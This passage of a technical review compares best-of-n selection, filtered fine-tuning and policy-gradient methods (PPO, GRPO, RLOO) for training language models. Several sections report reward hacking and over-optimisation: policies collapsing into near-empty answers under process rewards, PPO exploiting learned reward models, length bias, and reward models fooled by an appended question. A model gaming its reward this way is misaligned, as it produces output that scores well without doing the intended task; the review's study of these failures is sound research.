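*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error of GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry reward, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards improved both the quality and the variety of answers. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. *MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward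 variance still guarantee larger expected improvements under GRPO. This guarantee applies to the training reward, so it does not cover true quality when that reward is a flawed proxy.

The way developers collect comparisons can also change the gaps between scores without changing the ranking. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses comparisons between the best of N samples and an independent sample. With unlimited data and answers that rarely repeat, Bradley-Terry training gives each answer a score of (N − 1) × log F plus a constant, where F is the answer's quantile. The ranking is correct for every N, but going from N = 2 to N = 8 makes every gap seven times as large. The gap between two answers also grows with the share of samples that fall between them in quality. This second effect stretches some gaps more than others, so multiplying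 all the scores by a constant cannot undo it.

### Benchmark accuracy, best-of-16 and PPO

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared selection and training across many more reward models. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, on topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. They also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven other benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores predicted these best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

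Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, and averaged its scores over nine tasks. Its average before this training was 54.1. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below cover different tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
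| 9 built on Tulu, with training prompts like those in PPO | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| 3 built on Tulu, with deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models were the best at selection but barely improved the policy in PPO. Across all 17 reward models, the published best-of-16 and PPO scores have a correlation of 0.85, but it drops to −0.54 without the three models with reversed labels. Among the nine models in the first row, it is about −0.1. The PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any later decline.

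The mismatch occurred even though Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

The Llama-based reward models chose well among the starting policy's answers, so poor ranking of those answers is an unlikely cause. The scores may have separated the answers too little for PPO, or they may have become less accurate as the policy changed. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model. This bias matters less in best-of-n, where every candidate comes from the same policy. PPO could raise the reward by moving the policy towards the style of the reward model's base model, though they did not test this explanation.

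Not every benchmark predicts selection better than training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports weak rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

### Two scorers that selected equally well

*GRAM* (2025) reports that PPO exploited learned reward models more than best-of-n did. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example using process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trained a supervised scorer on mathematics solutions with the first wrong step labelled, and an unsupervised scorer on the same solutions without the labels, using a general language model's own probabilities that each step was correct.

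The two scorers performed almost identically at selection. When choosing among eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the supervised scorer averaged 60.0% accuracy across three benchmarks and the unsupervised one averaged 60.1%. Eight other process reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. At least one of the eight answers was correct 69.1% of the time, so a better scorer could have achieved higher accuracy.

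Reinforcement learning separated them clearly.

| Policy | Supervised scorer | Unsupervised scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Near-empty answers from about iteration 30 | A single step, then nothing, from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 iterations | No collapse in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred iterations | No collapse in 532 iterations |

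The supervised scorer gave about 0.65 to the near-empty answers, which were often little more than line breaks. The unsupervised scorer gave 0.94 or more to sensible opening steps that never reached an answer. This flaw was milder, but the policy still stopped solving problems.

The way training combined the step scores probably encouraged short answers. Selection used the score of the last step, whereas reinforcement learning used roughly the lowest score of any step. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so stopping early avoids the risk of a lower score. An earlier paper, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), found that policies trained on process rewards wrote nonsense or added unnecessary steps.

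To find out why the supervised scorer was more fragile, Gadetsky and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to build a third scorer from the unsupervised scorer's labels. The policy stopped producing near-empty answers and instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method.

Training on the supervised scorer was still useful before the collapse. With that scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.8% on the three benchmarks at its last good checkpoints, compared with 43.2% with a verifier that checked final answers and 47.3% with the unsupervised scorer. Adding the verifier's reward on 10% of the data did not reliably help, and the 1.5B model trained with the supervised scorer collapsed sooner.

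### Using best-of-n as a test before training

A very poor best-of-n result is a good reason to reject a reward model, since the reward models with reversed labels also did badly in PPO. A good result shows that the reward model ranks the starting policy's answers well, but it doesn't predict how fast training will improve the policy or when the policy will start to exploit the reward model's errors. A mediocre result is not decisive either. Of the nine matched reward models, the one with the lowest best-of-16 score (48.0) produced a PPO score of 60.2, higher than five of the other eight.

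Developers can also use the same samples to measure reward variance, which helps identify prompts the model can learn little from. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

A short trial run with the actual policy can expose faults that appear only once the policy's answers change, provided someone reads those answers. Such a run would have caught the collapse of Qwen2.5-7B at iteration 30, but not the collapse of the 1.5-billion-parameter model several hundred iterations later.

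## Filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients compared in training

Compared with policy-gradient methods, filtered fine-tuning usually draws new samples less often, learns nothing from low-scoring answers, and gives hard prompts a different weight. Most comparisons change several of these at once, so a difference in results can't be attributed to any one of them.

The earliest comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, used learned reward models and small language models that are now several generations old. Most of the more recent comparisons use a verifier instead of a learned reward model.

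### Filtering in rounds against PPO

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2023) repeats filtered fine-tuning in short rounds. In each round, the policy generates K answers to each of 2,048 prompts and is then trained for two epochs on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they had fine-tuned on dialogue answers that people preferred, and used a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how improbable the policy finds held-out preferred answers, so lower is better.

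| Policy | Proxy reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| RAFT, K = 8, no penalty | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, K = 8, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.03 | 3.95 |
| RAFT, K = 32, no penalty | 2.29 | 4.03 |

With 32 samples per prompt, RAFT achieved higher reward and lower perplexity than both PPO runs. Subtracting a KL penalty from each answer's score before ranking kept RAFT's policy closer to the reference policy, but it lowered the reward and did not improve perplexity. RAFT balanced reward and perplexity better than PPO only above a reward of about 1.85. PPO may be better for small changes to the model, because RAFT's first rounds of supervised training altered it considerably.

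In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, people preferred the answer from RAFT with K = 32 44 times and the answer from PPO with the weaker penalty 32 times, a difference that could be due to chance. When PPO used the stronger penalty, they preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times.

The comparison between RAFT and PPO was uneven. On the team's hardware, PPO's four models fitted in memory only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, whereas RAFT updated all the weights. RAFT's answers with K = 32 were also more than a fifth longer than PPO's, which may have raised their scores. RAFT still finished sooner, in 5 to 7 hours compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run.

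Filtering did not prevent over-optimisation. Dong and colleagues trained against two smaller proxy reward models and used the original model to measure the gold reward, which rose and then fell under both RAFT and PPO. With the smallest proxy, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO, but its gold reward then fell significantly. The fall usually came when the proxy reward's growth had slowed or stopped, so they recommend stopping early.

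Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, saved computation by training several times on each set of samples. ReST's Grow step samples many answers from the current policy. Several Improve steps then fine-tune the policy on the answers that score above a threshold, which rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. ReST also keeps human-written examples that pass the threshold, to stop the policy from drifting too far.

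"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" compares ReST with PPO on translation, using a learned model of translation quality as the reward. On German to English, the supervised starting model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. PPO reached 71.6 with 24 million samples. ReST reached 77.8 with 16 million samples from one Grow step, and 83.1 with 32 million from two. PPO also lost nearly 8 points of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST lost none, so PPO may have been exploiting the reward model. However, PPO gained only 0.7 points of reward, which makes it a weak baseline for this comparison.

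Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. Raters preferred a single Grow step, although further Grow steps kept raising the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less accurate as the policy moved away from its starting point.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a variant called ReST-EM for problems with right and wrong answers. It leaves out the human examples and starts each round of fine-tuning from the original base model. A rising threshold would have no effect there, because every correct answer has the same score.

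*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) refreshes the samples much more often. It draws a batch of answers (16, for example), keeps the best, takes one gradient step and samples again. It also adds a KL penalty to the supervised loss, using KL(π_ref, π) instead of the usual KL(π, π_ref). This penalty is large when the policy stops writing things that the reference policy often writes, so it protects variety. SuperHF reached its highest reward without the penalty, but then produced very similar answers to different prompts. Adding the penalty lowered the reward slightly and kept the answers about as varied as the original model's.

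SuperHF was also far less sensitive to its settings than PPO. When Mukobi and colleagues tried many combinations, 85% of the SuperHF runs raised the reward, compared with only 15% of the PPO runs. The loss exploded in 37% of the PPO runs. With good settings for both methods, the results varied about equally across 20 random seeds. PPO's instability therefore mainly affected the search for good settings, which took many months and hundreds of runs.

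SuperHF's drawback was that it took about six times as long to train as PPO, whereas RAFT was faster than PPO. One likely reason is that RAFT generates answers in large batches and trains on thousands at a time, while SuperHF has to generate new ones after every gradient step.

When GPT-4 judged the answers, a SuperHF model that started from an instruction-tuned model ranked first of eight. Both PPO models did worse than the models they started from, as did a SuperHF model that started from the base model, so filtering alone did not guarantee better answers.

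All three studies favoured filtering, but each compared the researchers' own method with a PPO baseline that was restricted by memory limits, had barely improved, or had taken months to tune. The results show that PPO was hard to use in 2023, but they are weak evidence that discarding bad answers improves a policy.

### Policy gradients without PPO's extra parts

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) ask whether the difficulties come from policy gradients in general or PPO in particular. They argue that researchers designed PPO for systems that start from random weights, where large, noisy updates can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few likely tokens, so its updates are steadier.

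Their experiments supported this. PPO reached a higher reward the less it relied on its value function to estimate rewards from unfinished answers. Removing the clip made no meaningful difference, as it had affected less than 5% of the loss on average. REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across Llama and Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also reports that REINFORCE raised the score from a learned reward model much more than PPO did, and suggests that errors in PPO's value function caused the gap.

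Ahmadian and colleagues also compared RAFT with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Both methods draw k answers from the current policy. For the four wine-stain answers, RAFT trains on A alone, while RLOO gives advantages of +0.37 to A, +0.10 to C, −0.17 to B and −0.30 to D. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat RAFT, PPO and DPO with every model and dataset they tested, and they attribute its lead over RAFT to better use of the samples.

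Dong and colleagues found RAFT more robust to noisy rewards than PPO, while Ahmadian and colleagues found RLOO more robust than RAFT. These findings can both be true because PPO and RLOO handle noise differently. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, random errors affected about a fifth of the prompts, shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. Such a shift has no effect on RAFT because it does not change which answer ranks first. RLOO cancels it by subtracting the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. PPO drew only one answer per prompt in that experiment, so it had no other answers for comparison, and the shift could make an answer appear better or worse than it was.

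With learned reward models, filtering in rounds did better than PPO, and a simpler policy gradient method did better than both. Lambert gives a similar account of the wider literature, in which many papers published after ChatGPT's release proposed limited fine-tuning as an approximation to RLHF, but later work repeatedly found RLHF and related methods hard to replace.

### Comparisons with a verifier

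More recent comparisons replace the learned reward model with a verifier. They test how well each method optimises a reward with few errors to exploit, so they cannot show which method works better with an imperfect reward model.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems. In every iteration, the current policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems, so both kinds of method used fresh samples. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

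| Method | What it trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Correct answers | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Correct answers, with PPO's ratio and clip | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | All answers, with no baseline | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | All answers, with a value function | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | All answers, compared within each group | 56.3% | 28.4% |
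| Reinforce-Rej | As Reinforce, but only problems with both right and wrong answers | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Plain RAFT was 4.0 points behind GRPO on the larger model and 2.5 points behind on the smaller one. RAFT++ reduced these gaps to 0.2 and 0.8 points by limiting how far the policy could move on each batch. Adding PPO's ratio without the clip made RAFT worse. Xiong and colleagues think the clip matters because the ratio occasionally becomes extreme. Their result contradicts Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that the clip is unnecessary.

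One explanation for the remaining gap between RAFT and GRPO is that RAFT's answers lost variety. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its answers quickly became more alike. It then had fewer new solutions to learn from, and GRPO overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues also examined why GRPO outperforms Reinforce. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of each, with no correct answer to make more likely instead. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero and so skips the problem. This happens often, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all four attempts 66% of the time. Experiments with controlled variants of Reinforce showed that skipping these problems accounted for most of GRPO's gain, while dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. Reinforce-Rej, which also skips problems where every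 answer is right, matched GRPO and moved less far from the reference policy for the same accuracy.

### The same 100 problems for both methods

In October 2026, Chaudhry found a much larger gap in an experiment testing whether filtering could match GRPO with the same problems, verifier and number of samples. The counting problems apply a series of steps to a range of integers. In one hard example, the solver must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each and find the median, which is 652.

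Chaudhry used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and rated each problem by how many of the model's eight attempts were right. One training set had 100 easy problems and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. A third, the curated set, kept the 73 mixed-difficulty problems that the model had solved in one to seven of the eight attempts. These problems are the most likely to give GRPO both right and wrong answers to compare.

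For filtering, the base model generated 192 answers per problem in a single round before training, or 19,200 answers for 100 problems. The policy then trained for several epochs on all the distinct correct answers. GRPO also used 19,200 answers, but it sampled 64 at each of 300 training steps, always from the latest policy. On the curated set, filtering had only 14,016 answers.

The design favoured filtering in one respect. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each of the three filtered runs and kept the best, but used a recipe from an earlier study for GRPO and did not tune it. Each method ran with three seeds on each problem set.

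| Training problems | Filtering | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The untrained model got 67.3%, so filtering barely changed accuracy when the model wrote its single most likely answer. When the model sampled answers at random, filtering raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. That gain may only reflect better formatting, since a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3% on the same measure.

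Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, and the models trained with filtered fine-tuning solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. The GRPO models solved 40.7% after training on easy problems, 58.0% after mixed ones and 52.7% after curated ones. On easy test problems, models trained with either method scored between 92% and 97%.

With 64 attempts per problem, neither the GRPO models nor the filtered fine-tuned models solved more problems than the untrained model. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, but the untrained model already solved 98% of the problems, which left almost no room for improvement.

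Chaudhry then repeated the filtering in three rounds on the curated problems, sampling from the latest policy each time. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points.

GRPO's answers were longer, and more of them reached the limit of 4,352 tokens and were counted as wrong. Even if every answer from filtered fine-tuning that reached the limit had been right and every such GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. GRPO hit the limit on 20% to 55% of a separate set of longer problems, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion about how well GRPO's advantage carries over to harder tasks.

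The experiment used one synthetic task and one base model, trained with LoRA. The smaller differences are also uncertain because running the same trained model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO beat this particular filtering recipe, though it may not beat filtered fine-tuning in general.

### What could explain the gap

Each comparison in the next table changes a different part of the method. The first uses a rule that checks the final answer. Only the comparison by Ahmadian and colleagues uses a learned reward model.

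| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath*, repeated or one-off sampling | Fresh samples | About equal at first, repeated sampling better later |
| Chaudhry, three rounds or one | Mainly fresh samples | Three rounds ahead by 3.2 points |
| Xiong and colleagues, GRPO or RAFT++ | Mainly learning from wrong answers | GRPO ahead by 0.2 and 0.8 points |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, RLOO or RAFT | Learning from lower-scoring answers | RLOO ahead with every model and dataset |
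| Xiong and colleagues, Reinforce-Rej or Reinforce | Which problems count | Reinforce-Rej ahead by 2.5 and 4.3 points |
| Chaudhry, GRPO or one-off filtering | All of these | GRPO ahead by 8.4 to 10.9 points |

**Fresh samples.** Chaudhry's three rounds do not perfectly isolate the effect of fresh samples, because they also used 18% more gradient steps and 18% more training answers than one round. The samples were refreshed only three times, compared with 300 for GRPO. Xiong and colleagues refreshed the samples in every iteration and found almost no gap, which suggests that more frequent sampling would have recovered more of the 10.9 points, though Chaudhry did not test this.

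A policy can reach a higher reward by training on another model's samples than on fresh samples of its own. Dong and colleagues used RAFT to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model, which reached a reward of 0.21 when trained on its own samples and 0.74 when trained on samples from a 7-billion-parameter model.

If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, subtracting a baseline between the two gives wrong answers a negative weight but does not change the expected update. The first gradient step on fresh samples is therefore the same on average whether or not the method uses wrong answers, as long as it keeps every correct one. Using wrong answers makes that step less noisy, and they have more influence when training takes several steps on the same batch.

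Updates that lower the probability of wrong answers also help to preserve variety. Suppose a policy solves a problem with algebra 40% of the time, solves it with a diagram 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. If it trains on a sampled algebra solution, the extra probability comes partly from the wrong answers and partly from the diagram solutions. If it lowers the probability of a wrong answer instead, both correct methods become more likely.

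Chaudhry summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, again with a verifier, that separated the effect of training on correct answers from the effect of training against wrong ones. Training only on correct answers raised accuracy at one attempt but lowered it over many attempts. Training only against wrong answers often matched GRPO. Wrong answers can therefore be useful, but the Reinforce results show that they can also do harm when the policy has produced no correct answer to the same problem.

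**Weighting by difficulty.** Chaudhry's filtered runs kept every correct answer, so most of the training data came from problems that the base model already solved. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 training answers came from them. An easy or medium problem contributed, on average, about six times as many answers as a hard one, and this ratio stayed fixed throughout training.

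GRPO's weighting changed as the policy improved. Once all eight answers to an easy problem were correct, that group no longer affected the policy update. The share of mixed-set groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end. Meanwhile, each improvement on a hard problem produced more correct answers to learn from. The effects of fresh samples and difficulty weighting are therefore hard to separate, because the weighting can adapt only if the method keeps sampling.

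Choosing better problems in advance did not have the same effect. Filtering did 2.7 points worse with the curated problems, although Chaudhry had predicted before the experiment that the curated set would recover most of GRPO's advantage over filtering on the mixed set. But curation only removed problems and left the imbalance among the rest. Limiting the answers per problem would have been a more direct test, which Chaudhry suggests but did not run. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) adjusts the number of samples for each problem during training, and reports that this improved PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO as well as RAFT. How to divide samples among problems is therefore partly a separate decision from which training method to use.

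GRPO automatically filters out a problem when all its sampled answers get the same score, as happens when a verifier marks all four answers wrong. A learned reward model rarely produces ties, so four bad answers usually get slightly different scores. RAFT then trains on the best of them as if it were a good answer, and GRPO magnifies the small differences, while RLOO's update stays small.

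## Comparisons judged by people and reports from developers

Most of the comparisons so far used a reward model, a language model or a verifier as the judge. Fewer experiments have had people rate the outputs of both selection and policy gradients, because human ratings are expensive. The three below date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are now several generations old.

### Best-of-64 and PPO on web research

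*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and optimised its score in two ways, with best-of-n and with PPO under a KL penalty.

People preferred the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter imitation model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Nobody compared best-of-64 with PPO directly, but under the Bradley-Terry model these two figures imply that best-of-64 would win about 61% of the time.

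Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 uses far more computation, with up to 6,400 browsing actions per question compared with up to 100 for the PPO model. The web is also unpredictable, and 64 attempts can visit many more sites before the reward model scores what they found. Unlike best-of-n, PPO needs careful tuning. Most of the answers in the reward model's training data also came from imitation and best-of-n policies, so the reward model may have been harder to over-optimise by selection than by PPO.

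Applying best-of-n to the PPO model was hardly better than using best-of-n alone. Both methods optimise against the same reward model, so combining them may add mostly over-optimisation. PPO had also made the policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n had fewer distinct answers to choose from.

The 58% figure also depends on how carefully the researchers tuned the baseline, an imitation model. Adjusting its training length and sampling temperature was enough to close much of the gap they had first seen between it and the PPO model.

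For their scaling experiments, Nakano and colleagues replaced the human raters with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n with up to 64 samples. They trusted it only for policies not trained with PPO. Most experiments with a simulated judge do not apply this restriction.

### Human ratings as optimisation continues

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper, researchers used PPO to train several policies against an early reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell while the reward model predicted more gains, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.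 One of these policies had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the starting model.

The researchers also tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, which corresponds to at most 6.6 nats. They compared selection by three reward models with selection by ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

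The paper reports that people rated the two methods about equally at the same proxy reward, but it does not include the data. This comparison can only cover rewards that both methods reached, so it does not show that best-of-n would have avoided the collapse if the researchers could have pushed it as far.

Labellers' choices also became harder to predict after training. The largest reward model agreed with a labeller 69.7% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but 62.3% of the time on pairs from the PPO policy of the same size. Agreement between labellers fell as well, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so much of the drop may have occurred because the PPO policy's summaries were closer in quality, rather than because the reward model failed on unfamiliar outputs.

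The researchers tested the reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers are not asking for advice, by adding "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered summary about 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one about 26% of the time. The reward models also favoured longer summaries, and PPO made summaries longer. After a statistical correction for length, labellers' preference for the PPO policies' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, but they still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

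### A different order in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared PPO, best-of-n and filtered fine-tuning on everyday instructions. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Crowdworkers compared pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons. The crowdworkers then compared each method's answers to 805 new instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

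The researchers repeated the whole procedure with simulated annotators, which were language models given different prompts. For training, they reversed a quarter of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency.

| Method | Win rate with human labels and judges | Win rate with simulated labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning on best-of-n answers | 45.7% | 41.9% |
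| Starting model | 44.3% | 36.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 or 1.8 points. PPO's lead over filtered fine-tuning with human judges is therefore much larger than the noise, but its lead over best-of-1,024 is less certain. Crowdworkers judged filtered fine-tuning barely better than the starting model, even though it trained on answers like those best-of-n returned. Dubois and colleagues conclude that training the benefit of best-of-n into a model is not straightforward. They used only one form of filtering, and later experiments with repeated rounds of fresh samples had better results.

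Best-of-16 had a human win rate of 51%, so taking 64 times as many samples brought no improvement. Across different numbers of PPO steps and different values of n, the human win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased.

This decline disappeared when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from GPT-4 using a single prompt. Best-of-1,024 then looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with people, so which method does better can depend on the source of the training labels. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers' majority about as often as another crowdworker did, but its labels were far more consistent. A held-out human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4 labels. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to over-optimise. The ensemble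 experiments with reversed labels also suggest this.

The crowdworkers also had a known bias towards long answers, and optimisation made answers longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO. (The paper gives the PPO figure in tokens, but no answer could exceed 300 tokens.) The PPO model had a higher human win rate than ChatGPT, which scored 52.9%, but the researchers had asked ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. In a similar test with simulated judges and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons and the PPO model won 44%. Some of PPO's lead over the other methods may also come from length.

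In AlpacaFarm, the reward model was trained only on answers from the starting model, yet PPO still did best, so a lack of PPO answers in the training data is not enough to explain PPO's weaker result in WebGPT. WebGPT's use of web search is a more likely reason, since 64 attempts at a search can turn up different facts, while 1,024 answers to a simple instruction draw on the same knowledge. Differences in tuning could also account for the reversal. Neither experiment gave the methods equal computation.

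### Meta's reasons for relying on selection

Developers' reports describe which methods companies chose for much larger models, but the companies were trying to build good products and had little reason to isolate each method's effect.

For Llama 2's chat model, Meta added PPO only after several rounds of filtered fine-tuning, so the final model is weak evidence of what PPO would have achieved alone. The loss of rhyming ability during those rounds is also hard to assess, because Meta noticed it by reading outputs and did not measure it.

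To save money, Meta chose between candidate models by their scores from its latest reward models, and asked people to rate only the major versions. To guard against over-optimisation, Meta compared these scores with those from a more general reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence. *Llama 2* suggests that regularly updating the reward model may have prevented divergence. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT a little over 60% of the time, a smaller lead than Meta's own reward models gave it.

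Meta also had to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, because the best setting for finding a high-scoring answer shifted with repeated training. For a model that had been through RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers. A developer who keeps the original temperature in later rounds of filtering may therefore get lower-scoring answers from the same number of samples.

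Meta chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3 in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives two reasons. The first is simplicity, since reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale" and the largest model had 405 billion parameters. The second is that, in Meta's tests, DPO needed less computation than methods such as PPO and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. The paper does not give over-optimisation as a reason. Meta published no figures for the PPO runs, so readers cannot tell how much computation or tuning they received.

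Meta used Llama 3's learned reward model to select answers for filtered fine-tuning and to help discard poor training examples. It kept an example if its reward was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks. The two ratings often disagreed. Accepting either one saved more good examples, but it also let through any example that one of them rated too highly.

Filtering produced a dataset that Meta's staff could inspect before training a model on it. In early rounds they found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. They removed or rewrote some of the affected examples and limited how often phrases such as "I'm sorry" appeared. A developer who notices the same problem in a model's outputs during a policy-gradient run has to change the reward or the prompts.

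A stricter filter could also lower benchmark scores. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 judge coding answers for correctness and style, and kept only the answers that passed on both. Scores fell because the filter had removed disproportionately many difficult prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Chaudhry's filtered runs, which used a verifier, had a similar shortage of hard examples.

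Training Llama 3's largest model on its own coding answers did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. Meta then required the model's programs to pass parser checks and unit tests, and generated about a million coding dialogues this way. The success of this method is evidence for filtering with a verifier, but not for filtering with a learned reward model.

### A project that found little benefit

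*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, reports that filtered fine-tuning brought minimal gains for the computation it needed. The developers concluded that a strong judge is vital and that publicly available models can struggle to pick the best of several answers. Filtering may have worked better for Meta because it had its own reward model, trained on a large private set of human comparisons.

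The same developers also tried to improve the model's mathematics with online DPO, which trains on fresh samples from the current policy. After 200,000 training episodes, accuracy had barely changed on school problems and had fallen on competition problems.

*Tulu 3* is unusual in having a section on methods that failed. Companies have little reason to publish such results, and a reader who sees only the final recipe can't tell which parts were necessary. If ten companies tried filtering and only the three that benefited described it, every published report would be favourable.

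### Filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training that alternates between the two approaches. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, entirely by GRPO on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in four stages.

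| Stage | Training | Source of the reward or filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning | None |
| 2 | GRPO | Verifiers, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
| 3 | Supervised training on about 600,000 filtered reasoning samples and 200,000 other examples | Checks of correctness and readability |
| 4 | GRPO for 1,700 steps | Verifiers throughout; learned reward models in the last 400 steps |

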